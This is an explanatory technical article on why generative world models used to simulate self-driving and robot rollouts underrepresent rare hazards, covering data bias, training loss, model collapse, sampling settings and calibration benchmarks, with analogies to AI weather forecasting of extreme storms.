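# Rare hazards in simulated rollouts: why generative world models miss them and what sampled futures can show about tail risk

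## What a simulated rollout is and what counts as a rare hazard

A generative world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop, given past observations and the actions a car or robot takes. It randomly samples possible futures, each of which is called a rollout. Developers of self-driving cars and robots use rollouts to train and test the software that chooses actions, and sometimes to compare actions before the machine carries one out. Much of what they want to learn concerns rare hazards, which are severe outcomes, such as collisions, that are improbable under normal operation. Tail risk is the probability of these events.

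In a typical case, a car drives at 10 metres per second (about 22 miles per hour) down a residential street towards a parked van that hides part of the pavement. Usually nobody is behind the van and the car passes, but on rare occasions a pedestrian steps out. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar scene, a left turn with a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle. The most likely future there may be an empty crossing, but whether accelerating is defensible may depend on the less likely future in which the pedestrian appears.

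### A distribution over futures

The camera images recorded before the car reaches the van do not settle what happens next. A world model therefore represents a conditional probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to many futures given the same starting point. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey of the field, write it as

p(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₕ | xₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁, l)

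where xₜ is the state of the scene at time t, the a's are the actions over the next h steps, and l is an instruction in words, such as a description of the task. The state can be a camera image, a compressed code for one, or a list of positions. Many models also take in earlier frames, since a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. The actions matter to the definition. Hou and colleagues do not count a video generator as a world model merely because its futures look plausible; the futures also have to change in the right way when the actions change. A model of the van scene that shows the same clip whether the car brakes or accelerates is of little use for judging either choice.

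Many world models that output video are diffusion models. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, outlines how one of them works. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores data, turns videos into much smaller arrays of numbers, and a second network learns to remove noise from these arrays. To generate a clip, the system starts from an array of random noise and applies the second network repeatedly, each time bringing the array slightly closer to one that could encode a real video. At each pass, the network also takes the opening image and the planned actions as input, so the clip continues the given scene. The autoencoder then turns the finished array back into frames.

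Rollouts from the same street and the same actions can differ because the sampler starts from random noise, and some samplers add more noise along the way. One rollout may end with an empty pavement and another with a pedestrian between the van and the car. A single clip doesn't show how probable it is under the model, so estimating the probability of the pedestrian usually requires drawing many clips and counting those in which one appears.

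### Policy, world model and scoring rule

The policy is the system under test. It receives observations and chooses the actions of the car or robot. In a driving test, the policy controls the ego vehicle, and the scene is shown from that vehicle's viewpoint. The policy and the world model form a closed loop when each one's output becomes the other's input. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the policy received images from four cameras and returned motions for a two-armed robot in one-second chunks. The video model generated what the cameras would show if the robot made those motions, and the policy chose its next motions from those images. After eight seconds, a human rater marked the rollout as a success or a failure. The team tested eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in simulation and on real robots. The simulated success rates ranked the policies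 in nearly the same order as the real ones, but they were lower.

Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis, has the same arrangement under different names. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the policy is the Driver, the world model is the Simulator, and a Critic scores the driving. The alternative is open-loop replay, in which engineers play back a recorded scene and the traffic does what it did on the day. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the other vehicles don't react to the car. Suppose the recording shows a human driver slowing at the van and a pedestrian crossing in the gap. A policy that does not slow will hit the recorded pedestrian, but a real one might have seen the car coming and waited. Replay gets the consequences of any new action wrong, and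 can make the action look either more dangerous or safer than it would be.

Some simulators output trajectories, the positions and speeds of road users over time. Others output what the sensors would record, most often video. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) also lists models that output laser scans or occupancy, a three-dimensional grid that marks which parts of space are filled. Trajectories take little compute, and the distance between car and pedestrian can be read directly from them. But they can't test whether a policy would fail to see a pedestrian if the policy is given the pedestrian's position. A video rollout also tests what the policy can detect through the cameras, including the half-hidden pedestrian at the van's bumper, but a person or program then has to recover distances and contacts from the pixels. Waymo's simulator combines the two approaches.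 A compact description of the scene governs how road users move, and generative models turn it into camera and laser data.

The most visible use is testing. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a team at the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving policy in a video world model and in real vehicles. On hazardous lane changes and late braking, the simulator ranked the versions as the road tests did. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, and the negative signs fit a matching ranking only if one measure rises as driving gets worse and the other falls. Because there were only six versions and both faults are far more common than crashes, the agreement is little evidence of how well the simulator predicts collisions. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles, and in 2026 it added the Waymo World Model, which it says generates camera and lidar images for simulation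 (Waymo, 2026).

The same loop can train a policy. The Xiaomi team let its policy drive inside the world model, scored the results, and adjusted the policy towards actions that scored well, which is called reinforcement learning. A hazard that never appears in the rollouts never lowers the policy's score.

Some systems also use the world model while they operate. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes agents that generate rollouts for several candidate actions and choose one by its predicted consequences. In the van example, the candidates might be to hold speed, slow down, or move towards the middle of the road. If the system generates twenty futures for each and no pedestrian appears in any of them, holding speed looks best because it saves time with no predicted harm.

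### Severity scores and the probability of a rare event

Testers need a rule for deciding when a rollout went badly. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring how probable a dangerous outcome is in ordinary traffic, rather than requiring a policy that always behaves correctly. Correct behavior is hard to define, and no policy can avoid every crash that other drivers cause. The paper gives the example of a car that can escape an out-of-control truck behind it only by running a red light. Whether that is correct depends on who else is at the junction and how the rules are written.

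Let X stand for one rollout, with everything in it that varies by chance, such as the weather and the behaviour of other road users. A severity score f(X) is a number computed from the rollout that says how close it came to harm. By the convention of O'Kelly and colleagues, low values are dangerous. A threshold γ (gamma) marks where danger begins, and the rare-event probability is

p = P(f(X) ≤ γ).

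The simplest estimate of p is the share of sampled rollouts whose score is at or below γ.

Their main example of a score is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long it would take two road users to touch if both kept their current speed and direction. For a car closing on something in its lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of the car, the time to collision is 2 seconds. If the policy starts to brake firmly half a second later (at 6 metres per second squared), the time to collision never falls much below 1.5 seconds, and the car stops with more than 6 metres to spare. The rollout's score is the lowest value reached, about 1.5 seconds.

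Post-encroachment time suits crossing paths better. It is the time between the first road user leaving the spot where the two paths cross and the second arriving there. If the pedestrian clears the car's path 0.8 seconds before the bumper reaches that point, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, even if nobody braked. Measuring it doesn't require guessing what either party would have done next, but it is undefined when one of them never reaches the crossing point, such as when the pedestrian steps back behind the van.

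The meaning of p depends on the threshold γ. With minimum time to collision and γ = 0, p is the probability of a collision. With γ = 1 second, it also includes near misses, which are more frequent and easier to count, but a policy with few near misses does not necessarily have few collisions. Neither version measures the harm a collision causes. With the same braking as before, the car hits a pedestrian at about 2 metres per second if they appear 13 metres ahead, and at about 8 metres per second if they appear 8 metres ahead. Both rollouts have a minimum time to collision of zero. To reflect injuries, an estimate of tail risk has to weight collisions by something like impact speed. Ma and colleagues object more generally to combining probability and severity into one number, because two situations with equal scores can leave very different room for recovery. For example, the car can swerve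 past the van on an empty road but not when a bus is coming the other way.

### How rare crashes are

*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports that Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024 and that 39,254 people died in traffic, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. Dividing the miles driven by the agency's count for a type of event gives the average distance driven per event, which shows roughly how rare such events are.

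| United States, 2024 | Number | Miles driven per event |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to the police | 6,180,241 | 533,000 |
| Non-fatal crashes with injuries | 1,676,700 | 2.0 million |
| Pedestrians injured | 71,635 | 46 million |
| Fatal crashes | 36,297 | 91 million |
| Pedestrians killed | 7,080 | 465 million |

The death rate has fallen since. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an early estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. Great Britain had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, about two fifths of the American rate for that year, according to *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*. Minor crashes are harder to count. The National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, which is more than twice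 the police figure. Anyone who compares a simulated crash rate with a real one has to know which crashes each one includes.

A policy's rollouts follow one car, but most crashes involve more than one, so the crash rate to compare them with is the rate per vehicle. Police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.9 million vehicles in 2024, so the average vehicle was in such a crash about once every 300,000 miles. It was in a fatal crash about once every 59 million miles. An eight-second rollout at 10 metres per second covers a twentieth of a mile. If such rollouts matched average American driving, about one in six million would contain a police-reported crash, and fewer than one in a billion would contain a fatal crash.

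Testers usually start from scenes like the parked van, where a collision in the next few seconds is more likely than on an empty road, rather than from average driving. It is hard to say how much more likely, because the official figures are based on miles driven, not on how often drivers pass parked vans.

### Three distributions

The probability p is defined only once we specify the distribution of X. One candidate is the distribution of outcomes if a car running the same policy approached many such vans on real streets. The policy is part of the definition because a car that creeps past the van faces different possible futures from one that speeds up.

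Another is the model as trained, which is the distribution the network represents after training, including any fine-tuning or compression into a faster version. The pedestrian may be more or less probable under this distribution than in the world. The model is calibrated if every outcome has the same probability under the model as it does in the world in the same situation.

Users see neither of these directly. They see clips sampled with a particular prompt, number of denoising passes, and settings such as classifier-free guidance, which pushes a clip closer to its prompt and usually makes the clips less varied. Changing a setting can change how often the pedestrian appears, even though the network stays the same.

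A hazard's real frequency, its probability under the trained model and its frequency in sampled rollouts can differ widely. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of 1,000 real approaches, the trained model assigns this a probability of 1 in 2,000, and the chosen sampling settings reduce it to 1 in 20,000. A batch of 1,000 rollouts would then have about a 95% chance of containing no pedestrian stepping out, although 1,000 real approaches would more likely than not include at least one.

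The work of O'Kelly and colleagues has the first of these gaps. They built their "base distribution" of ordinary traffic from neural networks trained to imitate drivers in public recordings of American highway traffic. The accident probability they estimated is therefore the probability of an accident among imitated drivers, and they write that such a number is meaningful only to the extent that data can be used to estimate how real drivers behave.

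## How rare events are lost between the world and the generated video

Before the pedestrian behind the parked van can appear in a rollout, a camera has to record a similar event, the recording has to enter the training set, the network has to learn it, and the sampler has to draw it. The event's probability can shrink at every stage, and at some stages it can fall to zero.

### Recording

American vehicles average one police-reported crash per 300,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that records 1,000 hours of driving at 30 miles per hour, or 30,000 miles, has about a 1 in 10 chance of capturing such a crash. Its chance of capturing a pedestrian injury is about 1 in 1,500.

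Rarity only partly explains the shortage of crashes in driving data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that nobody can safely collect crashes on public roads at scale, and that the drivers of the recording cars resolve most conflicts before they become crashes. Widely used datasets such as nuScenes and NAVSIM therefore contain almost no collisions, and the risky moments they do contain nearly always end safely. The preprint calls this distortion survivorship bias, because a model learns what follows a dangerous situation only from the cases that ended without a crash.

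Some of what the model learns this way is accurate. Most conflicts in real traffic end safely because somebody brakes, so a safe ending is often the right prediction for an ordinary driver. That prediction may be wrong when a tester asks about an action that the recorded drivers did not take. In the logs, cars brake when a pedestrian is in the road. A network can fit those logs by learning that braking prevents the collision, or by learning that cars and pedestrians never touch. Both explanations fit about equally well because almost none of the recordings show a driver who keeps accelerating.

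*ReSim*, by Yang, Chitta and colleagues, traces the errors of earlier driving models to this shortage of unsafe actions. Given a hazardous trajectory, those models tended to generate a safe future that did not match it. The team added 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA to about four million clips of real driving. One of the two programs that drove in the simulator chose its steering and speed at random. The added clips helped even with ordinary driving. On Waymo recordings the model had not seen, the gap between the requested and generated paths shrank by about a quarter.

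### Finite data

Recordings without any such bias would still leave out rare outcomes. An outcome with probability q is absent from n independent recordings with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 37% when q is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000. A developer can't list the outcomes that are missing, but a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates their total probability:

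missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds of outcome that occurred exactly once.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings of cars passing parked vans and sorts them by what happened. Almost all fall into a few familiar kinds, such as an empty pavement or a cyclist riding past. But 30 kinds occur only once each, such as a dog running out, a ladder sliding off the van's roof, or a child chasing a ball. The estimated chance that a new recording shows a kind of event missing from the dataset is then 30/10,000, or 0.3%, which is about one in 330.

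The formula is based on removing one of the 10,000 recordings at random and using it to represent the next one the fleet will make. The other 9,999 lack its kind only if it was one of the 30 whose kind occurred only once, which happens 0.3% of the time.

The estimate is only a total, so it does not show which outcomes are missing or how severe they are. It also changes with how finely the developer divides outcomes into kinds. The estimate assumes that future approaches come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and survivorship bias violates that assumption. If attentive safety drivers made all the recordings, the 0.3% applies only to further driving by attentive safety drivers, and an untested policy may get into situations that they never did.

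A neural network gives some probability to unseen outcomes that resemble its training data, but it does not set aside a fixed share for them, such as 0.3%. Nobody controls how much goes to, say, a child on a scooter.

### Training

Even if the dataset contains the pedestrian, a diffusion model can score very well on its training loss and still handle the pedestrian badly. During training, the developer adds noise to a recorded clip and the network estimates the clean version. The loss is the squared difference between the two, averaged over the whole clip. In a frame of 512 by 320 pixels from a camera with a 65-degree field of view, an adult 20 metres away is about 34 pixels tall and 10 wide, or 0.2% of the image. If the pedestrian is visible in 10 of a clip's 25 frames, and 1 clip in 1,000 contains such a pedestrian, those pixels are less than a millionth of what the loss averages over.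 Their share of the loss itself is larger, because moving people are harder to predict than walls and parked cars.

According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, background and overall appearance dominate a loss that weights every position equally, so the model generates attractive routine video but models nearby road users poorly. The preprint's "neutral world model", whose training data include accident videos, uses a loss that gives every position a base weight of 1 and adds weight inside boxes around vehicles and pedestrians. With this change, the generated road users followed prescribed paths more closely, and the gain was larger for pedestrians than for vehicles. But the researchers had specified where each pedestrian would go, so the test measured how well the model draws a given motion. It did not measure how often the model would generate a pedestrian stepping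 out unprompted.

Yang and colleagues found that a network can also reach a low loss without learning how things move, because when the added noise is weak, it can restore a frame by averaging the neighbouring frames. So they drew noise levels from the noisier half of the range two thirds of the time, instead of half the time, and added a loss term that compares the change between the restored frames with the change between the real frames.

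A model that outputs one prediction instead of random samples minimizes expected squared error by predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a pixel will show a pedestrian's dark coat (value 0) with probability 0.1 and bright pavement (value 1) with probability 0.9. The best prediction is 0.9, a slightly dimmed pavement that matches neither outcome. If the coat has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the best prediction is 0.999, and the pedestrian is effectively invisible.

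Diffusion models avoid this blur in principle. Each denoising pass still estimates an average, but only over the clean clips that are compatible with the current noisy one. As the noise falls, fewer clips remain compatible, and the sampler settles on one of them. The pedestrian would appear at the right frequency if the estimates were perfect, but a model with imperfect estimates can produce sharp clips that all show much the same future. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) illustrates this with a Galton board, on which a ball bounces left or right off rows of pegs. A model that sends every ball to the central bin has learned the average behaviour instead of the distribution around it.

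Researchers have documented the blur in weather models that make single predictions. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tested six such models on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. They beat physics-based systems on several standard measures of accuracy, but they generally predicted fewer episodes of extreme heat correctly than the leading European physics-based model. Much of the shortfall came from over-smoothed temperature maps that flattened the peaks. Some recent models have reduced the smoothing without losing accuracy, so it is not an inevitable result of learning from data.

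### Retraining on generated data

A developer who lacks hazardous footage may add generated clips to the next model's training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each model learns only from its predecessor's output. In the simplest case, each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample of M items from the previous one. An outcome with a probability below 1/M appears less than once per sample on average, and if one sample lacks it, no later model can produce it. An outcome that starts at 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing and a 0.1% chance of becoming the only outcome.

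Sampling alone causes this loss, even when the network has no flaws. The paper named the process model collapse and found that the tails disappear first. A small language model repeatedly fine-tuned on generated text performed worse over the generations, but the decline was minor when each round kept a random 10% of the original data.

Later research qualifies this conclusion. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but it cites several studies in which accumulating real data instead of replacing it reduced the problem. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. In the diffusion-model experiments of *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution stayed stable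 when 90% of each round's data were fresh and real.

A stable overall distribution can hide losses inside a rare category. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained a generator of clothing images for six rounds on a mix of real images and its own output, with random disturbances added to some of that output. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, the rare category, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, the number of clips with pedestrians might hold steady while clips in which a pedestrian steps into the road become rarer. The rate of loss can't be applied to driving, though, because the experiments used pools of only 128 examples and a category far more common than crashes.

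Filtering generated data can make the loss of rare events worse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied developers who keep only synthetic samples that resemble their own real data. If the real data lack some rare kinds of event, the filter removes those kinds, and collapse speeds up. A company that rejects generated clips for looking unlike its own crash-free recordings would have this problem.

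### Temperature and truncation

After training, the sampling settings can reduce a hazard's frequency again. Temperature is the simplest setting to analyse. Developers use it with models that generate video as a sequence of tokens, which are discrete codes for small pieces of the picture. At temperature T, the sampler raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 make common options more common and rare ones rarer.

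At T = 0.5, this means squaring each probability and rescaling. If the pavement stays empty with probability 0.99 and a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.01, the squares are 0.9801 and 0.0001, which sum to 0.9802. After rescaling, the pedestrian has a probability of 0.0001/0.9802, or about 0.01%. The 1% outcome has become almost a hundred times rarer, while the common outcome has barely changed. Even at T = 0.9, the pedestrian's probability falls from 1% to 0.6%. The earlier example, in which the sampling settings turned 1 in 2,000 into 1 in 20,000, corresponds to a temperature of about 0.77.

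Real samplers apply the temperature to one token at a time, not to whole outcomes, so its effect on the probability that the pedestrian steps out depends on how many unlikely tokens that requires. If it requires several in a row, each one loses probability separately.

Truncation is harsher because it can remove rare outcomes entirely. Top-p sampling, a common version, keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%, and discards the rest. In the two-outcome example, the empty pavement alone exceeds 95%, so the pedestrian's probability drops from 1% to zero.

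### Guidance and distillation

Most diffusion models have no temperature setting, but classifier-free guidance has a related effect. At each denoising pass the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

With w = 1 the result is simply the prompted prediction. Larger values push the clip towards features that set the prompt apart. Sadeghi and colleagues ran NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, a video world model, at w = 6 in their main tests, and they varied the scale in a separate experiment. In an idealised analysis, guidance gives an outcome x under a prompt c a probability proportional to

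p(x | c)ʷ × p(x)¹⁻ʷ

where p(x | c) is the outcome's probability with the prompt and p(x) is its probability without it. For w = 2 this equals p(x | c)² / p(x), which is the squaring from the temperature example divided by how common the outcome is without the prompt.

The division can change the result completely. Suppose again that a pedestrian steps out in 1% of clips with the prompt "a car drives past a parked van". The table shows how guidance with w = 2 would change that rate, depending on how often the same model shows the pedestrian without the prompt.

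| Pedestrian without the prompt | With the prompt, w = 1 | With the prompt, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

Guidance has the same effect as squaring the probabilities only in the top row, where the unprompted model favours neither outcome. In the bottom row, it makes the hazard more frequent because the prompt had already raised the hazard's probability. Unlike lowering the temperature, which favours common outcomes, guidance favours outcomes that the prompt makes more likely.

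Clips generated with guidance also don't follow the formula's idealised distribution exactly. The sampler combines the two predictions on noisy clips at every pass, and sharpening a distribution after adding noise gives a different result from sharpening it before. The size of the mismatch depends on w and on the sampler, so testers have to measure a hazard's frequency under guidance because they can't calculate it from the frequency without guidance.

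Few-step distillation can also remove outcomes. A diffusion model may need dozens of passes per clip, which is too slow for many uses, so developers train a faster "student" network to match the original "teacher" in a few passes. Some methods minimise a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability for a clip to the teacher's and averages it over clips the student generates. If the teacher shows the pedestrian 1% of the time and the student never does, the penalty is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. The penalty is small because the average covers only the student's clips, none of which shows the pedestrian. Inverting the ratio and averaging over the teacher's clips would make the penalty infinite, but this is harder to compute for this kind of model. A student that learns from a guided teacher also reproduces the effects of guidance, and the user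 can't remove them by lowering w afterwards.

### Prompt rewriting and refusals

Many commercial services pass the user's prompt to a language model, which expands it into a longer description before the video model receives it. "A car drives past a parked van" might become a calm suburban street in morning sunlight, and a pedestrian is less likely to run into the road in that scene than in the one the user asked for. Of the six video models that Sadeghi and colleagues tested, only Alibaba's WAN-2.7 had a setting for prompt expansion, and it was on. The interfaces of the other five had no such setting, so a user can't tell from the options whether the service rewrites prompts. Cosmos3-Super ran with a negative prompt, a description of what the clip should not look like. If a negative prompt lists things like distorted shapes or sudden jerks, it may steer the sampler away from crashes too.

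Many services also refuse requests for violent scenes or withhold finished clips that show injuries. Suppose a tester requests 1,000 clips, the service blocks 8, and the other 992 show no collision. Leaving out the blocked clips gives a collision rate of zero, but if all 8 showed a collision, the rate was 0.8%. The tester should therefore report blocked clips as unknown outcomes.

### A controlled experiment with storms

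In a finished video model all these losses overlap, so it is hard to tell which one removed a given event. In a cleaner experiment, weather researchers deleted one kind of event from a model's training data and then tested the model on it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, used FourCastNet, an NVIDIA model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data do not include it.

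The team trained FourCastNet on a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2015, and on four reduced versions of it. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. To remove the strong storms, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 3 to 5. They trained five networks on each dataset, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

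| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Storms intensify, though somewhat too little |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same as with everything |
| Strong storms removed worldwide (also a quarter) | Storms stall near 980 hPa or weaken |
| Strong storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
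| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran 255 forecasts per dataset by starting each of the five networks from 51 slightly different initial states. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained with strong storms predicted pressures below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without them, the hurricane weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, no forecast from the networks trained without strong storms reached the storm's actual lowest pressure. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

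The random removal shows that having a quarter less data did not cause the failure. The networks trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms about as well as the others did, so someone who checked only average accuracy would not have noticed the failure.

Transfer between oceans is a partial exception. Networks trained without strong storms from one ocean could use what they had learned from storms in another. In the Western Pacific, their forecasts were similar to those of the fully trained networks for 3 of 13 storms, and less accurate for the rest. All the training sets also contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help despite their low pressure. They work differently from tropical storms and have a different relationship between pressure and wind.

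In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell on Dubai in 12 hours, almost twice the maximum of 33 for that area in the training data of current AI weather models. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that Google DeepMind's GraphCast had predicted 55 millimetres five days ahead, while another model, FuXi, had predicted less than 33. The training data included similar storms in other parts of the world with as much rain or more. The researchers did not retrain GraphCast without those storms, so the evidence that it learned from them is indirect.

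In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness across all regions. They tested GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather on the local heat, cold and wind records of 2018 and 2020, including more than 160,000 heat records in 2020 (counted separately for each grid cell and time). The AI models predicted too few records, and those they predicted were too mild. The error grew almost in proportion to how far a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit. The European physics-based model did better on records at nearly all forecast ranges, although most of the AI models beat it on ordinary weather.

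Models reproduce extremes better when the training data include them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that the ACE2 climate models largely reproduced the hot and cold extremes in their training data. They also reproduced the errors of the physics-based simulation that had produced some of those data. A few examples may be enough. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that in the storm researchers' work, as few as five simulated extreme events substantially improved a model's ability to predict such events.

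How far the storm findings apply to driving is uncertain. FourCastNet makes one forecast from each starting state, whereas a video model draws many futures from the same state. Nobody has removed all collisions from a large video model's training data, retrained it and compared the results. If the storm findings carry over, recordings of near misses would teach a model little about what a collision looks like, but collisions recorded in one city would help it predict collisions in another.

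### Underweighted events and events outside the support

An event is underweighted if a generator gives it a lower probability than it has in reality, but still more than zero. It is outside the generator's support if its probability is zero. More sampling can eventually produce an underweighted event, but never one outside the support. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability q, a tester needs about 3/q rollouts. For the pedestrian who appears in 1 of 20,000 rollouts, that is about 60,000, which takes a lot of compute but is possible.

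In practice, the boundary between impossible and very unlikely clips is less sharp. A diffusion model's starting noise could in theory take any value, so almost any clip may have some tiny probability. But if a collision has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, a tester who runs a million rollouts will never see one and can treat it as outside the support.

The remedy depends on what removed the event. Truncation and output filters can reduce an event's frequency to zero even when the trained network gives it a reasonable probability, and switching them off brings it back. If the training data contain neither the event nor anything similar, changing settings won't restore it. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms needed other data, because running more forecasts would most likely have produced more storms that stalled near 980 hPa.

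A batch of 1,000 rollouts without the event doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a generator that shows the pedestrian once in 20,000 rollouts will usually produce such a batch too. A tester can instead check whether the training data contain comparable events, or start the model from a scene in which the pedestrian has already stepped into the road and see what it generates next.

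## Whether generated futures occur as often as real ones

The share of rollouts in which a pedestrian steps out is a good estimate of the real frequency only if the model is calibrated. Most benchmarks for video models don't test calibration. They score single clips for realism and consistency, or compare a pool of generated clips with a pool of real ones. *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does both for 14 models. One of its measures, the Fréchet video distance, compares statistics of visual features in the two pools. A model could do well on this measure and still be wrong about every scene. For example, if the car ahead brakes in half of the real clips, a model that makes it brake only in the other half of the scenes still gets the overall share of braking right.

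Three benchmarks published in 2026 test calibration more directly, by generating many clips from the same starting point. Two mostly use toy scenes, such as dice rolls, where the correct odds can be calculated. The third uses recorded traffic, where each situation happened only once and the correct odds are unknown.

### Dice, cards and roulette wheels

For the CaliBench benchmark, Sadeghi and colleagues chose nine scenes with known odds, including two Galton boards, a fork that sends a ball left or right, a person at a T-junction, a die, a deck of cards and a roulette wheel. Six current models each generated 32 videos per scene from the same opening image and prompt, with only the random seed changing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then recorded how each video ended. It marked a video as unreadable if, for example, the ball had vanished or a card showed both hearts and clubs. Its labels matched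 a human's on 152 of 162 videos.

The benchmark measures miscalibration by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a list of separate outcomes it equals

TV = ½ × Σ |observed share − true probability|

and runs from 0 to 1. Google's Veo 3.1 rolled the same face of the die in all 32 videos. That face had a share of 1 instead of 1/6, the other five had 0 instead of 1/6, and the distance is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

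Chance alone also produces some distance. A fair die rolled 32 times ends up about 0.16 away from even odds on average. Of the 54 combinations of model and scene, 44 had enough readable videos for a significance test. After a correction for the number of tests, 28 of those 44 differed from the true odds by more than chance would explain. The double pendulum could not be tested for any model because none produced more than three readable videos of it.

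In most of the errors, the model produced a few outcomes too often. For example, most models sent the ball on the Galton boards to the central bin far more often than the correct 24.6%. No model was best on every scene, and Veo 3.1 was the worst on dice but had the smallest distance on roulette. The 16 combinations that passed may still be miscalibrated, because 32 videos give the test an 80% chance of detecting an error on a two-way scene only if the distance is at least 0.24. An example of an error that large is a ball that goes left about 74% of the time instead of 50%.

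The benchmark's closest equivalent to a rare hazard is the green pocket of the roulette wheel, which has a true probability of 1 in 37, or 2.7%. Five of the six models produced it more often than that, from 1 of 21 readable videos for Veo 3.1 to 6 of 12 for Cosmos3-Super. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 never produced it in 31 videos, but a fair wheel would also miss it in 31 spins 43% of the time. On the animated Galton board, ByteDance's SeeDance-2.0 put too many balls in the two leftmost bins, which together should receive about 1%. A miscalibrated model can therefore generate a rare outcome too often as well as too rarely.

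The researchers also asked for particular faces of the die, which helps to separate outcomes a model generates too rarely from those it cannot generate. SeeDance-2.0 rolled a two in 3% of ordinary videos but in three of five when the prompt requested it, so it can generate a two but does so too rarely. HappyHorse-1.0 never rolled a two, three, four or six in 30 videos, even on request. The opening image showed only the one and the five, the faces that most models produced most readily. Five of the six models never produced a requested six. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van is also missing from the opening image of a driving scene, and may be hard to generate for the same reason.

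### Weaker guidance and unreadable videos

Only Cosmos3-Super let the researchers change the strength of classifier-free guidance, which makes the output follow the prompt more closely. They repeated the dice scene at seven guidance strengths.

| Guidance scale | Readable videos | Distance from a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 4.5 | 100% | 0.26 |
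| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 100% | 0.45 |
| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 |

At the two weakest guidance settings, the distance is no larger than the average for a fair die rolled so few times. At 3.0 and above, the die landed almost entirely on some faces and hardly ever on six. Guidance, rather than the trained network, therefore causes part of the miscalibration at the default setting.

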